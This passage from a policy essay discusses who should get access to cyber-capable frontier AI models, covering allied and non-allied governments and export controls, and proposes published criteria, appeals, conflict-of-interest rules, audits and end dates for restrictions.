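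Defense is also harder to distinguish from attack for governments than for companies. OpenAI supported Crossed Swords, a 2026 exercise organized by a NATO cyber defense center, in which participants built and ran AI agents for cyber operations. Training like this can help a country resist an attack, but the same people may later carry one out. Anthropic is more cautious about security firms that mainly serve military or intelligence customers. Neither company has published a rule for when an allied government's offensive work would disqualify that government from access.

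A government that gets access can also lose it for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. The June export controls made no exception for allies. When the US government began to ease the restrictions on Mythos 5, US institutions regained access first, while Glasswing's international partners had to wait. Anthropic announced on July 1 that access to both models had been restored, but it did not mention those partners separately.

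A second supplier would offer limited protection if it were also American, because the same government could restrict both. A European agency could keep an open-weight model in reserve, but the strongest ones that AISI tested are Chinese and several months behind. An agency that depends on a hosted model for urgent work should therefore ask before signing how much notice it would get of a suspension and whether it could finish its current investigations.

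The White House framework hasn't made matters clearer. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that it was uncertain whether any foreign government could become a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment, and the UK didn't respond.

Countries that are neither close US allies nor adversaries face the most uncertainty. In April, Anthropic presented Glasswing as a priority for democratic states and spoke of keeping the United States and its allies ahead, which leaves much of the world unmentioned. Its current verification program accepts government red teams, but the published requirements don't list which governments qualify. Under these requirements, a government team needs less evidence than a bank's team because it doesn't have to document its organization's security program. A national response team in Africa or Southeast Asia could prepare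 a strong application without knowing whether its nationality would decide the outcome.

Even an approved ally may hesitate to apply for the top tier. For example, a European grid operator that wanted Specialized Access to test its control systems would have to describe the attacks it wants to try, and Anthropic doesn't specify how much of that description US officials see. The operator could be giving a foreign government clues about where it expects its grid to be weak.

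Developers could let foreign applicants choose a reviewer from their own country's cyber agency, with the US government receiving only the result. The US government might refuse to accept another country's judgment for the most dangerous models. The case for sharing the decision is much stronger for defensive work in the lower tiers, where an impostor would gain less.

Countries where developers don't offer their models have no way to get early access. They still run much of the same software, and an infected hospital network there can spread malware elsewhere. International response groups such as FIRST could share findings and workarounds without sharing the model. This wouldn't help defend an unusual local network, but it takes little effort and doesn't require anyone to trust the receiving government with an exploit.

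### Rules that would make decisions checkable

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people shouldn't accept high-stakes AI outputs purely on faith in institutions. The same standard makes sense for decisions about who gets access to the models. Outsiders need enough information to notice when those decisions are unfair, whoever makes them.

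Publishing the selection criteria is the easiest first step. Anthropic already lists the evidence it wants for its Red Team tier, but the White House has not done this for its trusted partners. Published criteria usually omit how reviewers rank qualified applicants when there isn't room for all of them, and whether nationality counts. Developers should also publish how many partners they have in each sector and country, and name the security vendors among them. They can leave out the names of small utilities, since a public list would show thieves which accounts to steal.

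Developers should give rejected applicants a reason. An impostor could learn what to fix from a detailed reason, but a general category would be enough for most people: the developer couldn't confirm their identity, the evidence was too weak, the work didn't fit the tier, or the account wasn't secure enough. If the reason is secret intelligence, a reviewer with a security clearance could examine the intelligence on the applicant's behalf and confirm that it exists.

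Handling appeals wouldn't require a large staff. In the earlier illustration, a moderate check of 10,000 applicants turns away about 500 defenders and 45 attackers. If a third of those rejected appealed and each case took two hours, one reviewer could finish in about nine weeks and five could finish in less than two. Some attackers would appeal too, so reviewers should see the developer's full file and be able to uphold a refusal without revealing how the developer detected the fraud.

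The rules for conflicts of interest should depend on who decides. A developer should keep its sales and product staff out of access decisions, and should disclose when it gives access to an investor or refuses it to a competitor. Government officials should record whether their own agency wants the same computing capacity or has an intelligence use for the model, and should put any objection to a partner in writing. In April, the public learned of the White House's objection only because people talked to journalists.

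An outside auditor can test whether these rules work. The simplest method is to compare wait times and decisions for pairs of applicants with similar evidence, only one of which is a large customer of the developer. If customers regularly do better, the developer has to explain why. The auditor should check approvals as well as refusals, because an applicant who was approved through a friend in the sales department has no reason to appeal.

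Every restriction should also have an end date. On that date, the developer would have to open the capability to more defenders or publish its reasons for waiting. Emergency orders need a shorter limit. For example, a government could suspend a model for 14 days on its own authority, but would have to show its evidence to a court or a cleared review panel to get more time. Under that rule, the government would have had to present its evidence against Fable 5 by June 26, the day it began to restore partners' access.
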